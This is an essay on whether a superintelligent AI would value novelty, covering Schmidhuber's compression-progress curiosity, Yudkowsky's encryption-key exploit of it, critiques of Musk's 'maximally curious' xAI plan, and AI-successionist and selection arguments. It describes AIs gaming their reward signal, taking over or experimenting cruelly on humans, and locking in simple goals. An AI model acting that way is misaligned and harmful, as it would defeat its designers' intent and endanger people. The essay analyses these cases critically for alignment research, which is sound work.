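A taste for novelty stops the AI from settling on one recipe only if the taste is strong enough. A new recipe scores 0.5 on average and a nearly perfect one scores 1, so the AI loses about half a point by trying something new. A novelty bonus of 0.4 reduces the loss to 0.1, which only lengthens the search from 44,700 galaxies to 100,000. With any bonus above 0.5, the AI prefers an unknown recipe even to a perfect one and never repeats itself. But the AI would then value novelty as a terminal goal, as humans do, and its intelligence and liking for cheesecake could not give it that goal on their own.

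### Whether efficient searchers get bored

People often ask Yudkowsky and Soares whether an AI that makes titanium cubes would eventually get bored. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, they answer that an AI won't feel boredom by default, and that if it did, it would be bored by different things than we are. An AI that makes cubes acts from motives that have nothing to do with fun, so it isn't making a mistake that it could later notice.

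That deals with boredom as a feeling, but some of Yudkowsky's critics on LessWrong were talking about behaviour. An agent that keeps sampling the same part of a large unexplored space will miss whatever is elsewhere, so any efficient optimiser should tend to move on. One reader argued that this kind of boredom is useful for almost any goal, and that nobody needs to program it into an AI specially. The reader said Yudkowsky's AIs stop moving on only because his examples assume they have already explored the whole space.

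The reader is right about searching: the cheesecake AI never tries the same recipe twice during its search. But the reader's own example shows why this doesn't help. The reader wrote that a gold-mining AI would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes. This kind of boredom stops an agent from wasting effort. Once the AI has virtually found the best recipe, more research wastes effort, so an efficient optimiser gets bored with looking for novelty.

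Another commenter pointed out that fruit flies and coast guards both search in a pattern called a Lévy flight, which combines many short moves with occasional long jumps. The commenter considers this pattern mathematically optimal and regards boredom as an approximation to the best way of exploring. A superintelligence would have a better approximation, and so a better kind of boredom. But Lévy flights describe how to look for something, not what to do after finding it. A coast guard stops searching once it has found the missing boat. Fruit flies search again, but only because they eat what they find, which changes their world.

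The same commenter suggested that a paperclip maximiser would never run out of interesting mathematics, because infinitely many hard problems might bear on filling the universe with paperclips. Another reader replied that an AI can usually avoid or ignore such problems, and doubted that perfect play in a game is interesting. Mediocre players use many different strategies, but the variety shrinks as players approach perfection. In chess endings that computers have solved, the best moves often look arbitrary and illustrate none of the ideas that people enjoy in chess. Games have fixed rules, so this is only an analogy, but the laws of physics are presumably fixed too.

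Theoretical work on idealised agents also counts against the idea that intelligence ensures endless exploration. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had conjectured that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run, would in the long run do as well on average as any agent could from the situation AIXI's own actions had led to. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. So even an ideal reasoner may settle into a routine before it has found the best one.

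An agent can explore more than this, but doing so is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent which explores enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally in any computable environment will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated. Roughly, an agent that keeps trying everything will sooner or later try something fatal. The proof assumes that the agent can't find a way to secure almost the maximum reward forever. A superintelligence that wanted cheesecake for billions of years would have good reason to avoid that much exploration.

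Even an agent built to be inquisitive explores less over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and can be "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". Cohen and colleagues explain that Inq can gain only a finite amount of information about which environment it is in, so its probability of exploring falls towards zero.

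In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky gave a paperclip maximiser a low probability of having human-style boredom, and an evolved alien species a medium one. One commenter complained that he had given no arguments for these ratings. The cheesecake example provides one, at least for an AI with a single stable goal. Such an AI can search as cleverly as possible and still fill nearly every galaxy with the same thing, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee lasting novelty.

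The same commenter asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it mastered nanotechnology, fusion and dismantling planets. The question is fair for the search phase, because tens of thousands of galaxies with a different cheesecake in each would hold a lot of variety, even if they were a tiny fraction of the whole. If the AI enjoyed what it ate, someone who values variety among good experiences could think its search was worth more per galaxy than the endless repetition afterwards. If it felt nothing, the search phase would be worth something only if variety has value even when nobody experiences it, and the efficiency of the search doesn't affect whether it does.

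## Making curiosity the goal: Schmidhuber's compression progress and Musk's curious AI

An AI that wants cheesecake explores only as long as that helps it get cheesecake. To make an AI's curiosity last, its makers could try making discovery itself the goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on a mathematical version of this goal since 1990. In 2023 Elon Musk proposed a looser version as the safety plan for his new AI company, xAI, reasoning that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

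### Rewarding an agent for the bits it saves

Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes and does. One part of it, the compressor, re-encodes this history in fewer bits by using any regularities it has found. Another part, the controller, chooses what to do next. A learning algorithm keeps trying to improve the compressor, and whenever it succeeds, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved, which Schmidhuber calls compression progress. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) gives the basic rule as

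reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the number of bits each compressor needs to reproduce the agent's whole history. Both have to encode the same history, including the latest observation. Otherwise new observations would tend to count against the agent, because a longer history usually takes more bits.

Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short program that compresses the record of every falling apple. Einstein's general relativity saves more bits by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions. Once the compressor has learned a theory, it gets no further reward from apples that fall as predicted.

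Two examples in Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) show what the rule excludes. An agent that stays in a dark room always sees the same thing, so it can already compress its history almost completely. An agent in front of a screen of white noise can never compress what it sees. Neither saves any bits, so neither gets a reward. The reward comes only from patterns that the agent can learn but hasn't yet learned. This is closer to what people mean by "interesting" than Kolmogorov complexity is.

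### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber derives a theory of beauty from the same rule. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen takes few extra bits to encode, so it looks beautiful to that person. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty increases as the observer learns. A beautiful thing therefore becomes boring once the observer has fully learned its pattern.

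This explains why we don't want to hear a song for the eleventh time in a row, and why we may not want to hear one in a completely unfamiliar style. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to detect, and people who have studied its principles tend to like it more. A joke combines familiar things in a way that reveals an unexpected regularity, so the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts did separately. He compares the laughter to the "idiotic grin" he noticed on his own face while learning to juggle.

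Scientists and artists both try to produce data with regularities that nobody has noticed. A physicist designs an experiment and then states the law behind its results, while a painter's audience may feel the regularity without being able to say what it is.

The theory is better at explaining why people lose interest in things than why they keep them. In a 2009 live blog of one of Schmidhuber's talks, a writer for The New Atlantis objected that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. An AI that cared only about compression progress would have no use for a painting it had finished compressing, and could destroy it and reuse the materials for the next one. If such an AI were in charge of a universe, it might produce a great deal of art without keeping any of it.

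### The noisy TV

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors. He optimistically assumed that a predictor would improve wherever it was often wrong. But in 1991 he pointed out that if some part of the world is random, or too complicated for the agent to learn, the errors there never shrink and the agent keeps returning to it. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching a screen of static.

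Schmidhuber's 1991 system added a second network, which learned to predict how much the first would change. The system rewarded the agent for these expected changes instead of for errors. Static caused wildly varying errors but hardly changed the first network in the long run. Once the second network learned this, static earned the agent little reward.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) surveys the remedies researchers have tried since. Some agents seek information gain, which is how far an observation shifts their probabilities. Others seek progress at a task, or look for places where several models disagree. Agents that prefer whatever they have seen the fewest times end up visiting everything equally, and then stop learning. In another approach, a language model judges what is worth learning next. This works in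 practice, but it copies human taste, and an AI may learn nothing from what would teach a human something.

Researchers know how to stop rewarding an agent for watching static, but the agent may still have to study the static for a while to find out that there is nothing to learn from it. It would do better to predict this in advance, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why that is difficult. What counts as interesting changes as the agent learns, each test of a prediction may need a whole round of training, and it is hard to tell which of many observations caused an improvement.

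They propose to define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress, and ask when past progress is a guide to it. Imagine searching for explanations of some data, starting with the simplest and allowing more complex ones a bit at a time. Now and then the search reaches a real regularity, and the total description gets shorter. They prove that under two standard assumptions about where data come from, the chance of another such breakthrough is roughly

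2^(−s),

where s is the number of bits of complexity the search has covered since the last one. Ten more bits without a breakthrough make another about a thousand times less likely. The size of past breakthroughs hardly matters.

How much progress an agent can still expect depends on what kind of world it lives in. Suppose the best description so far takes 1,000 bits, the search has covered explanations of up to 200 bits, and at least one breakthrough is still to come. The agent should expect to shorten the description by only about 2 more bits if the data came from a monkey typing at random, but by about 400 if the monkey typed programs and the data are their output. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one of them. On average, the longer it had been since the last progress,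 the less progress was still to come.

Their definition helps an agent decide where to look, but doesn't change the source of its reward. The 2008 controller was already trying to maximise all its future compression progress, and a better forecast should help it get closer to that maximum.

### A machine that reveals its own keys

The talk that The New Atlantis covered was at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Yudkowsky was in the audience and later described the exchange in a talk at Stanford, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the only goal an AI needs, because science and art both serve it. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could serve it far better than science or art by encrypting streams of ones and zeros with a cryptographic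 key and then revealing the key.

Schmidhuber may not have meant his theory as a recipe for a good AI. The New Atlantis describes a talk about how minds work, and his papers on the subject also try to explain this. In the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he called attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "doomed", and predicted that the survivors would define good values in hindsight. He seems not to have thought that he had already found the right values. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to anyone who would give an AI this goal, whether or not Schmidhuber would.

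Suppose the machine encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like a million coin flips, so the agent needs a million bits to store it. Then the machine displays the key. The compressor can now replace the string with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key. If the compressor already contains the cipher's algorithm, the instruction and key might take 500 bits, which saves the agent nearly a million. A new physical theory that shortened a million bits of measurements by a tenth would save only 100,000.

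We can show that almost nothing beats this machine by adding up all the rewards in an agent's life. Most of the terms cancel, and if we ignore the length of the compressor it started with, what remains is

total reward = bits the observations cost when they arrived − bits they cost at the end.

The best possible observations therefore look completely random at first and turn out to be completely simple.

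| A million bits of | Cost on arrival | Cost at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Measurements, then a theory that saves a tenth | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Encrypted zeros, then the key | 1,000,256 | 500 | About 999,800 |

A sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit to encode each bit it observes, because it can always just list the data. The final encoding can't be shorter than zero bits. So no million bits of data could yield much more than a million bits of compression progress, and the machine already achieves over 99.9% of that.

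The machine can then pick a new key and start again. A person would understand the trick and be bored by the third string. The agent can also know the cipher and that the message is always zeros, but it still can't shorten the next string until it sees the next key. Its reward therefore never declines, whereas physics may run out of new laws to discover.

### Whether the key really earns the reward

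Under Schmidhuber's 2008 rule, the agent does get a reward when the key arrives. The old compressor has to encode the key along with everything else, but only the new one can use it. If the key arrives while the compressor is still working on an older copy of the history, the reward comes in the next round. Schmidhuber also gives a version of the rule that penalises slow programs by adding the logarithm of their running time to their length. Even a billion steps would add only about 30 bits, so the penalty doesn't change the result.

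But the learning algorithm must be able to use the key. A small neural network of the kind Schmidhuber had in 1991 would presumably never have learned to decrypt anything, so the machine's output would have looked like static to it. A superintelligence wouldn't have this difficulty. It would be designing the machine, so it could choose a cipher that its compressor could decrypt with the key but couldn't break without it.

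An ideal compressor always finds the shortest program that produces a string. A program that encrypts a million zeros with a particular key is short, so the ideal compressor would find it as soon as the string arrived, and seeing the key later wouldn't help it compress the string further. No other discovery would help it either, because it could never improve. Schmidhuber excludes such compressors, which no computer could run. His drive works only in agents that miss some regularities, and encryption can create regularities that they miss.

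The 2026 definition gives a less clear answer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object most interesting when it "unlocks new descriptions" of what the agent has already seen, and the key does that. But their mathematics is based on the shortest program that reproduces the data within a given running time. Encryption is fast, so a short and fast program for the string exists before anyone reveals the key, and in this sense the agent has nothing left to discover. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to this limit, but ciphers are useful because no practical learner can. A real agent that followed their advice to favour whatever has most recently yielded progress would keep returning to the machine.

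### Amending the goal

A rule that treated compressing one's own creations as cheating, and refused to reward it, would also exclude physicists who design their experiments and artists who make their paintings. Schmidhuber wanted to reward both. The AI could also get around the rule by having another AI build the machine.

The agent could still earn more from the machine than from the physical theory if it were rewarded only for discoveries that help to predict *future* observations. This rule seems more promising because Newton's law will still predict how apples fall next year, while a key unlocks only one string. But the machine could reveal each key halfway through its string. The agent would then predict the second half correctly and earn half a million bits, compared with 100,000 from the physical theory.

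Rewarding information gain instead would make the reward much smaller. The agent learns from the key only which of 2^256 possibilities is true, so it would get 256 bits of reward instead of a million. But if 256 random bits count as knowledge, the agent could skip the encryption and have a machine display random keys as fast as possible, which would be another noisy TV.

A better amendment would use a measure called sophistication, which is roughly the amount of structure in some data, excluding anything random. The structure of the encrypted strings consists of the cipher and the rule that the message is always zeros. It might take a few hundred bits to describe, and it is the same for every string. An agent rewarded only for new structure would therefore get a few hundred bits of reward from the first string and almost nothing from the rest.

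That would defeat Yudkowsky's machine, but no program can compute sophistication in general, so the AI would have to rely on an approximation and could look for flaws in it. Even without flaws, the AI might make a universe that is deep in Bennett's sense but has no one living in it. It could fill galaxies with objects like the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention both as artificial objects in which each discovery seems to uncover another layer of puzzles.

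Yudkowsky expects this kind of repair to fail anyway. In the Stanford talk he warns that a goal with five patches to stop it "blowing up" will blow up when the AI gets smarter, because the AI will search more strategies than its designers did. His machine is a good example. Science and art do produce compression progress, as Schmidhuber found, but he was comparing them with sitting in the dark. A superintelligence would compare them with everything it could build.

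### Musk's curious AI

Musk explained his plan in a live audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023. According to the transcript on Readwise, he thought a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI was probably the safest kind, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He was a huge fan of Mars, but found it much less interesting than "Earth with humans on it". According to xAI's own summary, reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, the AI is to be "maximum curious" and to minimise the error between what it thinks is true and what is true. The design magazine Dezeen quoted Musk as saying that trying to understand the universe was "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety.

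Musk also had a reason for avoiding the usual alternative of programming morality into an AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), quotes him as saying that anyone who does this has to decide whose morality to use. Alexander sympathises with this concern and values curiosity himself, but he thinks Musk's plan wouldn't work, and that the results would be bad if it did.

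He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer, as a control group. Scientists have built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they found out. Fortune (2023) drew a comparison with Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a computer keeps the last few humans alive to torment them.

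Keeping humanity intact may not be an efficient way to study it. Alexander suggests that the AI could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and then run simulations. It might prefer crude simulations because they take less computing power, like those in the game SimCity, where citizens are just sets of preferences about traffic. After a thousand years of studying people, it might replace them with sentient lizards for variety.

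### More interesting uses for the same atoms

Musk's comparison of humanity with Mars shows at most that an AI would prefer humans to bare rock. A *maximally* curious AI would keep humans alive for their interest alone only if it found them more interesting than anything else it could do with the same matter and energy. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will inevitably be far more interesting uses. An AI that wanted fascinating minds to study could build some, and for almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible minds wouldn't be human.

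Schmidhuber's definition lets us estimate this roughly, though Musk never said he meant interest in that sense. In 2007 Schmidhuber estimated that a brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second. For eight billion people that comes to 8 × 10^14 bits a second. An ordinary modern processor can encrypt about ten billion bits a second, so 80,000 processors could produce encrypted zeros at the same rate. Even if the AI could learn something from every bit of human experience, those processors would be about as interesting to it as humanity. Far fewer would be enough in practice, because most of our experience is either predictable or noise.

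Musk could reply that this is a silly kind of interest and that he wants an AI with a better kind. He could add that human civilisation took billions of years of evolution to produce and that an AI couldn't undo its destruction, so a curious AI would have a strong reason not to destroy it too soon. Keeping it would also take few resources, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. These are reasonable points about an AI that has other values besides curiosity. But an AI that values truth above everything else would want that light too, unless leaving the Earth alone taught it more. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that free and healthy humans are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. An AI might also preserve humanity as a record, by storing people's brains or a description of where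 their atoms were, and learn what it wanted from that.

The better kind of curiosity would also be hard to instil. AI companies train their systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and Alexander points out that many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose an AI uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may want to understand the world as people do. It may instead want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may be curious about everything that exists but not about things that don't exist yet, and so forbid people to have children. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but that people would find very boring. Yudkowsky's encryption machine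 is an example. A forum post, *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, concludes that maximal curiosity is about as hard to achieve as good values are, and wouldn't save humanity even if achieved.

Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders. Musk could tell it to be maximally curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could tell it to stop.

Musk has kept the goal but seems less sure of its safety. In a later interview with the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, he still said the purpose of bringing people's minds together on one platform was to increase "our understanding of the universe." But Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that he now says only that AI will "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he would want to be there to see it even if it were not. xAI has also had trouble controlling its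 own AI, Grok. In 2025 the company instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI's instruction was not an attempt to make Grok curious.

### What the two goals would build

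A superintelligence that maximised compression progress would probably fill its universe with encryption machines. The strings they produced would all be different and look like noise, but a short, fast program could generate each one, so they would have low Kolmogorov complexity and almost no logical depth.

Unlike the puppet shows, they would have an audience, the AI itself. Schmidhuber thinks an agent that compresses its own history will form an internal symbol for itself, because it is present in everything it observes, and that we could call the agent conscious whenever it uses that symbol. But having a symbol for oneself doesn't obviously involve feeling anything. If the AI did feel something, and its reward was anything like the pleasure of discovery, its universe would contain a mind that was delighted millions of times a second. A hedonist should consider that universe better than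 one full of cubes and about as good as one full of hedonium.

Yudkowsky's own test for worthwhile novelty is whether an activity gives us insights we didn't already have. That test can't explain on its own what is wrong with the machine, because if we measure insight in bits saved, every key brings an enormous insight. To rule the machine out, we have to judge that some insights matter more than others, which compression progress was supposed to make unnecessary. We have to say, for example, that learning why apples fall is worth more than learning that another million random-looking bits were all zeros.

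A weaker AI with the same goal might do much better. If it never thought of the encryption machine, or its compressor couldn't use the keys, it would have to get its reward from physics, mathematics and art. Its discoveries would be real, and if it enjoyed them, its universe might be well worth having for as long as the discoveries lasted. But nobody could rely on this, because it would depend on the AI never noticing the best way to get what it wanted.

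Musk's goal could lead to a wider range of results because he hasn't said what "interesting" means. If it means interesting to thoughtful people, the universe might be full of strange minds, new art and unanswered questions, but an AI would need a good deal of human taste to aim at that. Even human curiosity doesn't include concern for the thing being studied. Suppose an AI kept half its subjects happy and the other half in misery. Its universe would contain minds, variety and real discoveries, but if the misery outweighed the happiness, the cubes would be better.

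## Growing intelligence as its own measure of value

Some thinkers would welcome an AI-made universe, with or without humans, as long as the minds in it kept growing more capable. David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". These thinkers disagree about what would make such a universe good, and complexity matters less to them than their critics often assume.

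### What each of them values

Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He argues that no government or organisation runs the world from a single point of view, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will eventually gain resources and power. His claim is a prediction, and he accepts that the outcome could be good or bad.

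Sutton bases his pride on a four-stage history of the universe, from dust to stars to life to designed entities. Living things replicate, so parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence. If people understand a mind because they designed it, they can change it deliberately, and it can go on to design others. So Sutton celebrates intelligence that is understood and can redesign itself, and he doesn't mention complexity.

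Today's AIs don't fit this description well, because their makers only partly understand the training process that produces them. Sutton himself compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that he asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. But he also uses children as his example of minds that people make without understanding them.

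Patel objected that kinship with our successors is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand the future to them. Sutton replied that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people. If he means this as a condition, it rules out an AI takeover, however intelligent the AI is. That condition is hard to reconcile with his remark, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, that creating superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good".

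The British philosopher Nick Land values something narrower: intelligence that increases itself. lumpenspace's *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post that draws heavily on Land, explains that he thinks self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources become goals themselves under selection, rather than just means to other goals. The highest of these goals is intelligence, because it improves all the others. For Land, complexity is at most a by-product, and his theory doesn't require more than one mind, or a mind that feels anything.

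Intelligence usually means how well an agent can achieve its goals, whatever they are, so a mind that wants only more intelligence needs some other task to measure its progress. It could get better at proving theorems, predicting the weather or winning wars, and each choice would lead to a different universe. A commenter on lumpenspace's post similarly argued that intelligence, like mathematics, can grow in endless directions. Someone who cares which direction it takes must value something besides the growth.

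Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), who write under pseudonyms, hold that physics favours matter that captures more free energy, which is energy able to do useful work, and turns more of it into entropy. Their aim is to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and they treat energy use partly as a means to that growth and partly as a sign of it. A speaker quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* likes the idea of climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use, but doesn't see that as the greatest good.

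Variety also matters in their theory as a means to improvement. Jezos and bayeslord cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that, roughly, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population grows at a rate of 1 and half at a rate of 2. The variance is 0.25, so the average rises quickly. Once selection has raised the faster type to 99% of the population, the variance is only about 0.01 and improvement has almost stopped. New variety would still be worth having in a changing world because it would help the population adapt, but in a stable world the theorem gives no reason to object if the best design fills every galaxy.

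Jezos and bayeslord also seem to care about consciousness. They talk about spreading its light to the stars, and say we needn't worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence because these would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they don't explain why. If two minds do the same things with the same energy and only one of them feels anything, selection can't favour either.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. In his essays and talks, he asks that such a successor be conscious and keep developing new powers and new forms of value, so he doesn't think every powerful AI would qualify. Complexity matters to him because a mind with more powers may be able to find or create goods that humans can't imagine. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a "Worthy Successor" series, and TechTarget's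 *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* also discusses the idea.

Three imaginary universes bring out the differences. The entries are inferences from what these thinkers value, since none of them has discussed these cases.

| View | Soares's puppet shows, with nobody there | One mind that grows for ever and feels nothing | A thousand happy civilisations that have stopped growing |
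|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Little value, because nothing is designing new minds | Probably good | Unclear |
| Land | Little value, because intelligence has stopped growing | Good | A dead end |
| Effective accelerationism | Little value | Good if growth is enough, doubtful if consciousness matters | A failure to adapt |
| Faggella | Not worthy | Not worthy | Good, but short of what is possible |

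None of them has to admire the puppet shows, because they value a process that produces complexity, and the AI in Soares's parable ended that process when it arranged its own dismantling. The second universe is a harder test, because to call it good, Land must say that intelligence has final value even when nobody experiences anything. Many people who admire intelligence in humans and other animals may be admiring what it lets those creatures feel, understand and do for one another.

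### What physics favours

The thermodynamic argument rests on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who studies matter that keeps receiving energy from an outside source, as the Earth does from the Sun. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post about the theory, accepts England's derivation but doubts that it supports claims about the destiny of the universe.

England's equation compares the chances that a system will end up in either of two states. It adds up four things:

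- which state is closer to thermal equilibrium
- which could more easily revert to the starting state
- which dissipates more work on average on the way there
- which dissipates it more consistently

Dissipating work means turning useful energy into waste heat. All else being equal, the system is more likely to end up in the state that dissipates more. But all else is rarely equal, and the other terms contain all the details of chemistry and biology that the theory was supposed to let us skip.

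The post gives the example of a tree sealed off with a patch of soil, so that only light and heat can get in or out. The tree turns sunlight into waste heat, but bare soil would do so at about the same rate, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total, yet it has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies it with energy.

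Even if physics favoured life and intelligence, that wouldn't make them good. The post points out that infant death was also a natural tendency, and humans have done their best to prevent it. And if the tendency towards life and intelligence were truly irresistible, nobody would need to join a movement to help it along.

Anyone who valued dissipation for its own sake would have to accept a very dull universe. Supermassive black holes already hold more than a trillion trillion times as much entropy as all the stars. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so merging two equal ones roughly doubles the total. According to the post's calculation, dropping a bacterial colony's nutrients into any realistic stellar black hole would produce more entropy than letting the bacteria eat them and multiply. An AI that wanted as much entropy as possible should therefore throw its galaxies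 into a few enormous black holes. Mass, charge and spin completely describe a black hole from the outside, so this universe would be even simpler than one full of titanium cubes.

Entropy and complexity also change differently as cream mixes into coffee. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated a grid of particles with cream at the top and coffee at the bottom. At each step, their program swapped a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring, unlike particles. To measure complexity, they averaged the colour over blocks of cells, which left only the larger pattern, and compressed the blurred picture. They used the size of the compressed file to estimate the blurred picture's Kolmogorov complexity.

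The entropy kept rising, but the complexity, measured by the size of the compressed picture, rose and then fell. It was low when the picture showed two plain bands, grew as fingers of cream reached into the coffee, and dropped again as everything turned the same pale brown. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette also studied a version in which the particles move independently and can share a cell. They proved that the complexity of that version never becomes large, although its entropy rises too.

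An accelerationist could reply that a cup of coffee is a closed system, whereas a civilisation can maintain its structure for as long as it has free energy. That is true, but the supply within reach is finite. If a civilisation with enough for a trillion years doubles its consumption, the supply lasts half a trillion. At best it gets twice as much done each year, so the total stays the same. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, which is some reason to hurry, but only to put out the stars and save the hydrogen. That would mean dissipating *less* energy for now.

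### Whether selection would prevent a dull universe

The selection argument in lumpenspace's post is mainly about which goals would survive among AIs that compete and improve themselves, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. lumpenspace uses it against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but doubts that realistic training and competition would produce one.

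The argument is that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, is hard for an AI to keep. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend its territory against rivals that pursue intelligence and power directly. Those rivals don't have this burden, so they should win. A system that fills space with copies has "stopped climbing", and better systems will overrun it. lumpenspace adds that human drives broadened as human intelligence grew, so that an urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the afterglow of the Big Bang.

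lumpenspace offers this as grounds for expecting a universe full of complexity, but not for expecting to enjoy it. The post says the argument gives "no guarantee of human compatibility", and in the comments lumpenspace says that complexity beyond our comprehension might be far from good news for us. Asked about AIs that value themselves above humans, lumpenspace agrees that peaceful coexistence is not a likely outcome.

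The strength of the argument depends on how much caring about paperclips slows an AI's growth. Growing from one kilogram to the mass of a billion galaxies takes about 170 doublings. An AI slowed by 10% completes only 153 doublings in the same time and ends up with less than a hundred-thousandth as much mass as a rival that isn't slowed. If the slowdown is 0.1%, it ends up with 89% as much. The smaller figure seems more plausible, because an AI can work on science and defence like its rivals and leave the details of paperclips until it is ready to make them. An early start could easily outweigh such a small handicap.

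One reader objected in the comments that the orthogonality thesis is about what a designer who understood intelligence could build, not about whether competition favours all goals equally. This is fair, but it doesn't address the prediction about competition. Lumpenspace suggested that an AI clever enough to conquer the world would notice that its goal was an accident of training. Another reader replied that they know human values are an accident of evolution and still care about them. An AI could feel the same about cubes, or go on making them without feeling anything.

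A third reader questioned whether selection favours intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful without much of it. The reader argued that if small programs could replicate using almost no resources and copy useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of fast, simple agents might outcompete a few very clever ones. lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for the galaxies, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. That may be right about ants, which evolve slowly, but the reader was describing programs that would evolve quickly.

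lumpenspace agrees that the most serious objection concerns a singleton, a single agent that controls everything within reach. One reader suggested that becoming one may not be very hard, since the largest organisations on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. lumpenspace replies that even a singleton must repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. If it stops getting smarter, it will decay like the British Empire, and selection will resume among its parts.

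This shows that a singleton would keep needing intelligence, but not that it would need to devote most of its resources to thinking. The AI could use a millionth of its matter to think about threats and turn the rest into cubes. lumpenspace concedes that the argument would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a simple goal before selection had time to act.

Fierce and lasting competition would be a better way to prevent cubes, because any AI that wasted matter on them would fall behind its rivals. But music, friendship, leisure and consciousness would also survive only where they helped an AI to win. The result might be extremely complex, since rivals would have to keep outwitting one another, yet contain nothing that anyone enjoyed.

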